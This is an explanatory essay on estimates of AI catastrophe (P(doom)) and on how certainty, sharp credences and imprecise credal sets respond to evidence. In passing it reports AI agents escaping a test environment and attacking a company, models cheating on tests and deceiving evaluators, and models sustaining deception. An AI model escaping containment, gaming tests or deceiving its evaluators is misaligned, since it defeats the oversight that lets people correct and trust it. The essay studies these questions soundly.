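# Near-certainty and total uncertainty about AI catastrophe: how each responds to evidence

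## What people say about the chance of AI catastrophe, and how belief is measured

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly of the risk. Estimates vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Some individuals fall well outside that range, including a few above 99.9%. Others decline to give a figure because they think nobody could know it.

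Does a person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99.9% or 0.1% learn any more from evidence than a person who says the chance cannot be known? Philosophers often model the second attitude as a set containing every probability from 0 to 1, and that set stays the same whatever the person finds out. This looks like a serious defect, but someone who says 99.9% both before and after an experiment doesn't seem to learn much either. To compare the two, we need to establish what people claim, which is often narrower than the headline number, and measure how far a given piece of evidence should move each of them.

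### Near-certain doom, usually with an "if"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the earliest researchers in AI safety, is the usual example of an extreme forecaster. Axios (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives his figure as 99.99%. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, the host described that number as the chance that AI causes human extinction within a hundred years, and asked whether he had missed a couple of nines. Yampolskiy told him to keep adding them, explaining that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each one logically adds another nine.

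If humanity had a one in ten chance of escaping each of four independent routes to extinction, its chance of escaping all four would be one in 10,000, making extinction 99.99% likely. But the routes share a first step. Yampolskiy's argument assumes that people will first build human-level AI and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all humans together. If there is a 1% chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century, the chance that it causes extinction this century cannot exceed 99%, however many ways it could do so.

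Yampolskiy's latest statement avoids this problem because it is conditional. On 1 September 2026 Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), asked him whether he had changed his odds. Yampolskiy replied that the 99% "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the separate nines do not correspond to anything about a particular model. He compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would give zero odds of success. He thinks that if superintelligence arrives, humans will not control it and it will eventually act against them. Later in the interview, recalling a talk he gave at a climate change conference, he put the catastrophe two or three years away. He was less definite about when anyone will build superintelligence. He first said the leading labs would probably get there in 2027, but later said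 that a process of self-improvement could start around then and that he didn't know how long it would run. He also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would make little sense if he thought extinction was 99.99% likely even with a ban.

Yampolskiy says he took almost a decade of work on the control problem to reach this view, so arguments have changed his mind substantially at least once. It is harder to say whether anything could change it back. When Hagens raised the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, Yampolskiy took it as confirmation of what he had published in 2012 about AI escaping confinement.

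The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same "if". Commentators tend to leave out this condition. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, the writer Sebastian Mallaby described Yudkowsky's view as "a 100% probability of doom". Yet his interviewer had just remarked on how optimistic Yudkowsky was about part of the problem, and Mallaby went on to complain of too much faith in policy.

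A person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe can depend heavily on whether it assumes that superintelligence will be built. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and 50% sure that anyone will build it, has a P(doom) by that route of 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 50%. If a treaty cuts the chance of building it to 10%, her P(doom) falls to about 10%, while her conditional credence stays at 99%. An observer who tracked only her conditional credence would think that nothing could change her mind.

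### Near zero, and in between

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding AMI Labs, holds roughly the opposite view. The figure attributed to him, below 0.01%, dates from April 2024, when he called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. His more recent statements don't give a number. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In the September Axios article, he says that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison has no time frame, and how low it puts the risk depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

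The most carefully stated recent estimate in the middle range comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. This estimate covers a specific event and period. MyJoyOnline reports that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later systems able to improve themselves.

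Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is often mentioned alongside Hubinger, but he was answering a vaguer question. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. One person's answers to several versions of the question show most clearly how much the choice of event matters. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that building it would lead to extinction. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he gave no number. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more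 robust alignment, and that most people "could" die if that happens.

Hinton puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%, but, as Axios reports, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In 2024, he had put the risk above 50% based on his own impression, then adjusted it to 10 to 20% after taking everything into account.

### Wide ranges, and no number at all

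In July 2023, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90% for the probability of AI catastrophe. The range circulates without a date or a condition. His January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, gives no probability of catastrophe, but it describes how his view of alignment changed. Early in 2025, several new models were cheating on tests and deceiving their evaluators, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Anthropic's main check is an automated audit in which one AI system tries to get the model under test to misbehave and another judges the transcript. The Claude models of September and November 2025 did much better on this audit than those of May. Leike writes that the memo did not age well and that he is now more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, though he still considers the alignment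 of superintelligence an unsolved problem.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues against asking experts for a single probability of AI catastrophe. Probability works well for randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, but Lohn thinks it works badly for ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. In his view, most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, because there are no repeated past cases to count. He cites a finding that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. That statistic is usable, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving or how society would respond. Rather than give a single number, he would have experts report separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it, using two quantities called Belief and Plausibility.

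### Credence and the Bayes factor

To say how much any of these people ought to move, one needs a scale. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If someone's belief comes down to one number, such as Amodei's 0.25, that is a sharp credence. The standard rule for changing it is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) states as follows for a claim X and a piece of evidence E:

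p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

The left side is the new credence in X after learning E and nothing else. To find it, we discard every possibility in which E is false and see in what share of the rest X is true.

Seeing a test result raises the credence in a claim from 0.5 to about 0.909 if the result has a 50% chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false. The probability that the result occurs and the claim is true is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that it occurs and the claim is false is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The result's total probability is therefore 0.275, so the new credence is 0.25 / 0.275.

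Odds give the same answer with less work. The odds on a claim are p / (1 − p), so a credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, or "one to one". The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, in this case 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

A Bayes factor of 10 turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 10 to 1, which is a credence of 10/11, or about 0.909. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a result with a 5% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false would have moved the credence just as far. Evidence against the claim has a Bayes factor below 1, and irrelevant evidence has a factor of 1.

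### The log-odds line

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, a Bayes factor of 10 adds 1 to the log-odds, a factor of 100 adds 2, and a factor of one tenth subtracts 1. Belief is then a position on a straight line that extends infinitely in both directions, with even odds at 0, belief in doom to the right and disbelief to the left. A given Bayes factor moves a belief the same distance along this line wherever it starts.

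| Answer | Credence | Odds on doom | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | below 0.0001 | below 1 to 9,999 | below −4 |
| A forecaster at 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −3 |
| Hinton | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 to 9, up to 1 to 4 | −0.95 to −0.60 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 0.25 | 1 to 3 | −0.48 |
| Even chance | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Even chance after a Bayes factor of 10 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 1 |
| Leike, 2023 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 to 9, up to 9 to 1 | −0.95 to 0.95 |
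| A forecaster at 99.9% | 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 3 |
| Yampolskiy's 99.99% | 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 4 |

These people are not all answering the same question, so the table is more a guide to the scale than a ranking of opinions. Going from 50% to 90.9% is one step on the line, and so is going from 99.9% to 99.99%, although the first change looks much larger in percentages. Each nine that Yampolskiy adds is also about one step. His 99.99% and LeCun's 0.01% are eight steps apart, so if the two did mean the same event, moving one to the other's position would take evidence with a combined Bayes factor of about 100 million.

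A credence of exactly 1 has no place on the line, since the odds would be 1 divided by 0. Credences of 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 lie further and further to the right, but certainty is at infinity, on the right for doom and on the left for safety. It therefore matters whether Yampolskiy means his comparison with perpetual motion literally. If he gives control of a superintelligence a probability of zero, his conditional belief is at infinity, and 99.99% is the wrong figure for it.

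### Beliefs that fill more than a point

Some philosophers think a single number is often the wrong model of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the claim that the world will be more than four degrees warmer by 2080. Someone might choose a credence of 0.75 but have no reason to prefer it to 0.75001. When the evidence cannot settle such a question, a person's belief can be represented by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each have a sharp credence in every claim. When evidence comes in, each member conditionalizes on it separately, and the person's new belief is the set of the members' new opinions.

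A simple example is an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every member of the committee assigns a probability of 1/3 to drawing red. Their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, and nothing known about the urn favours one member's probability over another's.

A credal set covers a stretch of the log-odds line. A bounded set, whose values stay away from 0 and 1, covers a finite segment. If Leike's 10 to 90% expressed such a set, the segment would run from −0.95 to 0.95. A vacuous set includes every value between 0 and 1, so it covers the whole line. Hubinger's "more than 10%" falls between these cases. Taken literally, it covers everything to the right of −0.95, though Hubinger presumably did not mean to include probabilities close to 1.

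A published range may show how a person's answers vary from day to day or with the definition of doom, or what other people can reasonably think, rather than a credal set. For example, a 10 to 90% range is attributed to Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI taking over, if it arrived very soon, below 10% or above 90%.

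### Declining to give a number

Most people who refuse to state a P(doom) probably don't hold the vacuous set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the elicitation of that belief, and both from a person's introspective access to it. Someone may have a fairly definite credence but think it irresponsible to publish, or may be unable to tell precisely what it is. The standard way to elicit a credence is to see what a person would pay for a bet on the claim, but this fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

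A single figure can also be mistaken for a precise belief. According to Axios, a P(doom) of 10% inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who means it that way states one probability but has a range in mind, possibly a wide one. Whether a person offers a figure is therefore weak evidence of whether their belief is a single probability or a range.

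The vacuous set is very demanding to hold. It includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of doom and a one-in-a-billion chance of safety. Someone who holds it therefore cannot say whether doom is more or less likely than a coin landing heads, or than any other event with a known chance strictly between 0 and 1. Ordinary agnostics often make such comparisons. LeCun calls every guess wild, but he also ranks AI catastrophe as less likely than nuclear war. If he thinks a nuclear holocaust has at most a 10% chance, that ranking alone rules out every probability of AI doom above 10%. Lohn wants evidence reported more carefully, which would be strange if no evidence could make a difference.

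Asking people to compare an event with one of known probability is the most practical way to find out what they believe when they refuse to give a figure. Suppose someone won't give a figure for an AI catastrophe this century, but grants that it is likelier than a particular ticket winning a million-ticket lottery. She has then ruled out every probability below one in a million (left of −6 on the line), so her belief isn't the vacuous set, which includes every probability from 0 to 1.

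## Certainty: why probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 cannot be revised

A person who gives AI catastrophe a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 is as immovable as one who holds the vacuous set. The proof is short. Suppose her credence in a claim X is 0, and some evidence E had a positive probability before she learned it. "X and E" cannot be more probable than X alone, so its probability is 0 as well. Conditionalization then gives:

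p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E) = 0 / p(E) = 0

A credence of 1 in X is a credence of 0 in not-X. Since not-X stays at 0, X stays at 1.

Suppose someone is certain that any superintelligence will eventually kill everyone. A lab builds one, it runs for a year without harming anybody, and every audit comes back clean. Say this outcome had a 90% chance if the system was safe and a 0.09% chance if it was not, so the evidence favours safety by a factor of 1,000. Her new credence in doom is (1 × 0.0009) / (1 × 0.0009 + 0 × 0.9) = 1. She should be astonished, because she gave this outcome less than one chance in a thousand, but she will go into next year's audits with the same credence of 1.

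Philosophers often call such a starting credence dogmatic. (James Pryor's "dogmatism" is an unrelated theory, on which a perceptual experience can justify a belief without any prior reason to trust one's senses.)

### Evidence that had no chance of arriving

The proof assumes that E had a positive probability. Suppose instead that she was certain everyone would be dead within ten years of the first superintelligence, but she is still alive eleven years after it arrives. She had given this observation a probability of 0, so applying the formula means dividing 0 by 0. The result is undefined, so the formula doesn't determine whether she should keep her belief or drop it.

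Any sensible person would drop it, and some philosophers have changed the mathematics to allow this. The usual approach, which goes back to Karl Popper, treats conditional credences as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, explains that the only requirement is p(X | E) × p(E) = p(X and E). If p(E) and p(X and E) are both 0, any value of p(X | E) satisfies it. She can therefore have believed all along that if she were still alive after eleven years, she would have been wrong. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, defends treating conditional probabilities as basic on the general ground that people make sense of "the probability of A, given B" even where B has probability zero.

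This lets her give up certainty, but only after an observation she was sure would never happen. Any observation she thought possible would still leave her probability at 1. Someone certain that AI will never cause extinction is in a worse position, because extinction would refute him most directly and nobody would survive to observe it.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a claim a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone can show it to be false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains that Cromwell was trying to talk the Church out of supporting the return of Charles II. The Church assumed that it was acting on the Word of God, and Cromwell asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

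Lindley's example, which Statistics How To quotes, is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a probability of zero will not change their mind even if an army of astronauts returns with samples of the cheese, so Lindley recommends leaving it a little probability, perhaps one in a million. If the samples are a billion times more likely on a cheese moon than on a rocky one, they change odds of a million to one against into a thousand to one in favour, but odds of zero multiplied by a billion are still zero.

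The exception for logic covers claims such as 2 + 2 = 4, which no observation could count against. Yudkowsky is wary even of this exception. De Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, quotes him doubting that anyone could reach 99.99% confidence in a claim like "53 is a prime number". He reasoned that anyone who tried to make 10,000 independent assertions of that sort would get more than one wrong. This seems too strict for 53, which anyone can check by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. His reasoning is more persuasive for arguments with many steps, and 99.99% is also the probability Yampolskiy gives for extinction.

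### Infinite log-odds

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities, just as infinity isn't a real number. Both are infinitely far from any intermediate credence on the log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move a person from such a credence to 0 or 1, or back. He wouldn't even be certain that a die will show a number from 1 to 6, since it could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it. He concedes that, without 0 and 1, mathematicians would need new proofs for theorems that assume the probabilities of all possibilities add up to exactly 1.

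His proposal is hard to combine with ordinary conditionalization, which sets a person's credence in E to 1 once she learns E, because p(E | E) = 1. As Hájek points out, someone who starts with no certainties about the world will acquire one as soon as she learns anything in this way. If she learns that a model passed a safety test, and the lab later admits that it misreported the result, conditionalization gives her no way to lower her credence that the model passed.

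### Uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for people who are not quite sure of what they have observed. An experience changes a person's credence in E to some new value, p′(E), which can be less than 1. Her new credence in X is then a weighted average:

p′(X) = p(X | E) × p′(E) + p(X | not-E) × p′(not-E)

Under Jeffrey's rule, someone who is 70% confident that a lab reported a test correctly gives a weight of 0.7 to what she would believe if it had and 0.3 to what she would believe if it had not. She can lower the 70% later, so the rule avoids creating new certainties.

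Jeffrey's rule does not change the certainties she already has. If her credence in doom is 1, it is 1 whether the report is correct or false, so the average weighted by her credences in those two cases is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. *Bayesian Account of Diachronic Coherence and Dogmatic Attitudes* (2020) reaches the same result for both rules. If she tried to apply Jeffrey's rule to doom directly, lowering her credence from 1 to 0.9 because of some unsettling experience, the rule would require her credences conditional on there being no doom. The standard formula leaves those undefined because "no doom" had probability zero.

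### Who can expect to converge

The standard Bayesian reply to worries about different starting credences is that enough shared evidence will bring people together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known version of this claim in 1962. Suppose two people conditionalize on the same endless series of observations. If they initially agree on which events have probability zero, each can be certain that the gap between their predictions about everything still to come will shrink towards zero. A person who gives doom a probability of 0 and a person who gives it 1 don't meet this condition.

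People can also fail to meet the condition in a less obvious way, because it covers what happens in the infinitely long run. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, describes a probability function on which a series of zeros and ones comes from tossing a fair coin. Every series of k digits has a probability of 1/2^k, so no finite series has probability zero. But someone with these credences will never doubt that the coin is fair. After a million ones in a row, she still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one. A second person, equally certain that ones come up 60% of the time, stays at 60%, so the two will never converge even though they agree about which finite series are possible.

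A middling credence can therefore be as unresponsive to evidence as an extreme one if it rests on certainty about something else. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, considers a coin that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. A person who remains sure that the coin is fair, which Lewis allows may be unreasonable, should still give heads 50% on the next toss. Similarly, a forecaster who is certain that AI has exactly a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year will give 1% for next year whatever happens in this one.

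Convergence theorems also describe what people should expect given their own starting credences, which may be overconfident. Gordon Belot, whose argument Weatherson discusses, imagines someone trying to work out whether an endless series of zeros and ones is periodic. She succeeds if her credence that it is periodic eventually stays on the right side of 50%. Suppose she is open-minded, in the sense that whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would push her credence below 50% and another would push it above. Belot proved that if she has sharp credences, she must be certain in advance that she will succeed. But the series on which she would succeed form a meagre set, which is small in a precise topological sense.

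### Should every possibility get some probability?

Philosophers call their version of Cromwell's rule regularity. It requires a rational person to give zero probability only to what is impossible. Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 with an argument about bets, which *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out. If a person gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0, she should regard £0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays its holder £1 if it rains. If she gives such tickets away, she could lose money but could not gain any.

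Lewis had two other reasons. He wanted people to be able to conditionalize on anything that might turn out to be true. All such claims must then have positive probability, because the ratio formula divides by the probability of the claim being conditionalized on. He also thought it unreasonable to "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence for them.

The main difficulty for regularity is that there are sometimes infinitely many possibilities. Easwaran's example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that its exact centre lands on the vertical line dividing the board in half is less than 1/10, because the line fits inside a strip a tenth as wide as the board. The chance is also less than 1/1,000, because the line fits inside a strip a thousandth as wide, and so on. The only ordinary number left is 0, yet the dart could land on the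 line. Similarly, a fair coin could land heads on every one of infinitely many tosses, but the only ordinary number left for that probability is 0.

Hájek shows that the problem arises for any collection of mutually exclusive possibilities too large to fit in even an infinite numbered list. At most ten of them can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. All the possibilities with positive probability would therefore fit in a numbered list, so the rest must have probability zero.

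Lewis's answer was to let credences take infinitesimal values, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016) defend such a theory in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* objects that merely shifting or rotating a set of outcomes can then change its probability.

Easwaran's objection matters more for learning. If X starts with an infinitesimal probability and E has an ordinary positive one, p(X | E) is at most p(X) / p(E), which is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that had an infinitesimal or zero probability could raise X to an ordinary probability. A person can therefore satisfy regularity and still be as stubborn as the one Lewis complained about.

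Easwaran also answers the betting argument. A person with zero credence in rain can turn down the bet because she might lose and cannot win, even though its expected value is zero. *Bayesian Account of Diachronic Coherence and Dogmatic Attitudes* goes further, arguing that it is fine to give a fallible claim a probability of 1 if one can withdraw it later, and that the updating rule, conditionalization, is wrong to forbid the withdrawal. This probably better describes people who say they are certain and then change their minds.

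These objections don't support a probability of 0 or 1 for AI catastrophe. The dart and coin examples each involve one exact outcome among infinitely many. Catastrophe and survival are both broad outcomes that could come about in many ways, so a person can reject regularity for darts and still follow Cromwell's rule about AI.

### "Impossible" and "a category error"

Probably very few people in the AI debate hold a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is short of certainty. LeCun's "below 0.01%" technically includes zero, but he would more likely have said zero if he meant it. Mallaby attributed the figure of 100% to Yudkowsky, who has argued that 1 isn't a probability. Survey answers of 0% or 100% may just be rounded.

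The hardest case is Yampolskiy's claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Whether certainty is reasonable depends on the kind of impossibility he means. Tang explains in *Regularity Reformulated* that Shimony would allow a credence of 1 only in truths of logic, while Robert Stalnaker would allow it in anything a person knows. Tang thinks Stalnaker's standard is too loose for most defenders of regularity, because it would let someone be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. By Shimony's standard, even perpetual motion can't be given a probability of 0, because physicists rule it out using the laws of thermodynamics, which they learned from experience. A mathematical proof that control is impossible would come closer to meeting this standard, but logic alone can't establish whether real systems satisfy the proof's assumptions.

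Certainty can also come from a definition. If "superintelligence" means, among other things, a system that humans cannot control, then the claim that humans cannot control a superintelligence is trivially true. No evidence bears on that claim, only on whether a lab's new system meets the definition. If the system follows instructions for years, it probably doesn't. Someone could keep a credence of 1 in the claim while their P(doom) fell a long way.

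A sceptic might say that it is a category error to worry about AI wanting power, because programs are not the sort of thing that can want anything. Taken literally, this makes both "the program wants power" and its denial meaningless, so neither has a probability, not even 0. But P(doom) concerns whether people die, and software can shut down a power grid whether or not it wants to. The sceptic's credence in doom is above 0 if he grants this kind of disaster even a small chance, and exactly 0 if he rules it out under every description.

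To tell whether someone is certain or only using strong language, one can ask whether any observation with some chance of happening would change their probability even slightly. Someone who conditionalizes from exactly 0 or 1 has to answer no, so anyone who can honestly name such an observation is only nearly certain.

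## Why a vacuous set never moves, and the rules proposed to free it

A vacuous set stays the same for a different reason than certainty does. Someone who is certain of doom has a single credence of 1, which conditionalization leaves unchanged. In a vacuous set, relevant evidence changes every credence between 0 and 1, but the set still covers the same range.

Suppose a test result favours doom by a Bayes factor of 10. Every member of the set then moves one step to the right on the log-odds line. The member at 0.5 moves to 0.909, and the member at 0.091 replaces it at 0.5. Because the line extends left without end, every position is refilled this way and the set as a whole doesn't change. A Bayes factor of a billion moves every member nine steps and also leaves the set unchanged.

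Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to at least Isaac Levi's work in 1980, and gives a short proof for a set that includes 0 and 1. Evidence can't change a credence of 0 or 1, and the new credence is a continuous function of the old one, so as the old credence runs from 0 to 1, the new one takes every value in between.

The vacuous set never moves because it has members arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, so it has no ends for evidence to shift. Its width has little to do with this, since a set running from 0.000000001 to 0.999999999 is almost as wide, but its ends lie about nine factors of ten either side of even odds, and evidence shifts them like any other point.

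The person does learn something from the test. Every member now gives the result a probability of 1. Every member also gives doom a higher probability than before, except those that put it at 0 or 1. This is how Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, defines evidence that definitely favours a claim for someone with a credal set. She can therefore say, without contradicting herself, that the result supports doom and that she has no better idea than before how likely doom is.

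### Sets that are stuck at one end

Suppose someone won't say how small the risk is, but is sure that it is no more than 90%. Her set is (0, 0.9], where the round bracket means that 0 is excluded. Evidence against doom by a factor of 10 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 0.9 to 1, so the upper end falls to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.474. The lower end stays at 0, so her set is now (0, 0.474].

Evidence for safety can keep lowering her ceiling. If it favoured safety by a total factor of about 9,000, her ceiling would fall to 0.001, and she would agree with the sceptics for most practical purposes. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of doom would raise her ceiling from 0.9 to 0.989, but no evidence can raise her floor, so she can never conclude that doom is likely, or even that it is more likely than winning a lottery.

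Hubinger's "more than 10%", taken literally, would be stuck at the upper end. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of doom would raise the floor from 0.1 to 0.526, and an equal factor against would lower it to 0.011, but the ceiling would stay at 1 whatever the evidence. Someone who held this set could therefore become convinced of doom, but no evidence could reassure them.

### Joyce's coin

The best-known example of belief inertia comes from the philosopher Jim Joyce, who imagined a coin of completely unknown bias. In Vallinder's version, a person's credences for heads on the first toss run from 0 to 1. She then sees 500 heads and 500 tails. Her range for the next toss still runs from 0 to 1, though most people would now be confident that the coin is very nearly fair.

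Here the members differ both in their starting credence and in how quickly they respond to the tosses, because each assigns its own probabilities to the coin's possible biases. Some members work like a tally that starts with imaginary tosses and adds the real ones. After 1,000 real tosses, half of them heads, a member that started with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail gives heads a probability of 501/1,002, or one half, on the next toss. A member that started with 49,099 imaginary heads and one tail gives it 49,599/50,100, or 0.99. Another million tosses, half of them heads, would bring this second member down to 0.523, but a member that started with about 49 million imaginary heads and one tail would still be at 0.99.

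Vallinder points out that every member of this kind eventually gets close to the truth, so a person who held any one of them as her sharp credence would learn the coin's bias. But the set as a whole never converges, because however much evidence comes in, some of its members would need more to get close to the truth.

Not knowing a coin's bias doesn't always have this effect. Joyce also describes an urn in which every coin that favours heads has a partner that favours tails by the same amount. A coin drawn from this urn could have any bias, but because of the symmetry, every member of the set gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the first toss.

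Joyce accepts that the person with the unknown coin learns nothing. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her opinion, and "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." This is more plausible for the coin than for the test result with a Bayes factor of 10. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, some members of her set give heads a higher probability than before and others a lower one, so she has no settled view of what the tosses show. With the test result, every member moves in the same direction and by the same amount in log-odds, so she knows what the evidence shows about doom but still can't narrow her range.

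### From one coin to nearly every belief

Vallinder argues that the reasoning that leads to inertia about an imaginary coin, which might be tolerable on its own, leads to inertia about almost everything. He is criticizing the view that a person's credal set should contain every probability function compatible with their evidence, and no others.

This view is attractive because treating possibilities as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on how one divides them. Vallinder gives the example of an urn known only to hold a hundred marbles. Dividing the possibilities into "black" and "not black" suggests a probability of 1/2 for drawing a black marble, but dividing them by the eleven basic English colour words suggests 1/11. Nothing about the urn favours either division, so it seems more honest to keep all the probabilities than to pick one. The same problem arises with AI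 catastrophe. Treating doom and no doom as equally likely gives a P(doom) of 1/2, but splitting doom into extinction and permanent subjugation, and treating all three possibilities as equally likely, gives 2/3.

Someone who follows this rule and has no evidence yet starts with a vacuous set for every claim that logic alone doesn't settle, because any probability is compatible with what she knows. She may accept that if she learned the chance of an event, her credence should match it, but this only constrains what she would believe after learning the chance.

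This position is very hard to get out of. She could learn that the claim is true, or learn its chance, but people seldom learn chances directly. She could infer from a coin's symmetry that heads has a chance of one half only if she knew that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. Knowing that takes some physics, and she has a vacuous set for physics too. She could defer to an expert, but her credence that this person is an expert is also vacuous. And by her own standards, an expert whose precise opinion goes beyond the evidence isn't worth deferring to.

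Vallinder concludes that a person who starts with a vacuous set will keep the widest possible probability range for any claim unless her evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. She can still say that four heads in a row are likelier than five, because that holds under every probability function. But if a friend sometimes orders the hottest curry on the menu, she can't rule out a 0.1% or 90% chance that he will order it tonight, though both figures are clearly wrong.

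This is a problem for anyone who refuses to give a P(doom) because AI catastrophe has no track record. Lohn contrasts AI with cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. If ignorance meant starting from a vacuous set, those statistics wouldn't narrow it, just as a thousand tosses didn't narrow the set for Joyce's coin. So someone who is confident about the probability of cyberattacks must have started with a narrower set, and needs a reason for not doing the same with AI.

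Vallinder doesn't think credal sets are a mistake in general. He suggests either letting people choose a narrower starting set than their evidence requires, or adding more structure to the sets. The first option weakens the case for credal sets, because their supporters objected to sharp credences mainly for going beyond the evidence. It may also fail to restore learning, since Vallinder proves that in the coin case a range that stops short of 0 and 1 can still fail to shrink.

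### Is the vacuous set a possible state of mind?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Rinard responds that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. On her view, a narrower set can model any real person's beliefs, even if incompletely. If Rinard is right, evidence can move the agnostic about AI, and it is a mistake to describe her as holding every probability. An agnostic who grants that doom is more likely than a lottery win already has a narrower set.

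Peter Walley, who wrote a standard work on the statistics of imprecise probabilities, was less troubled by the problem. He thought the vacuous set was a trivial model suited to complete ignorance, which is itself a trivial state. He didn't expect it to be much use in practice, but noted that sets close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if a set of probabilities runs from 0.001 to 0.999, evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 raises its lower end to just above 0.5.

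Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, questions an assumption both sides usually share, that rules of rationality apply to each member of a credal set separately. She points out that asking each person in a group to lift a piano is different from asking the group to lift it. Some requirements can apply only to a group, such as a band director's order that a marching band spread out to fill a football field.

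Conditionalization is usually applied to each member of a credal set separately, and belief inertia arises because every member is updated exactly as the rule requires. A rule for the whole set could require something else, such as a narrower range after a thousand tosses, which would make no sense for a single probability function because it has no range to narrow. Moss uses rules of this general kind to defend credal sets against the charge of inertia. She wants to show only that supporters of credal sets have more options than people had realised, and she doesn't try to prove that having such a set is rational, let alone required.

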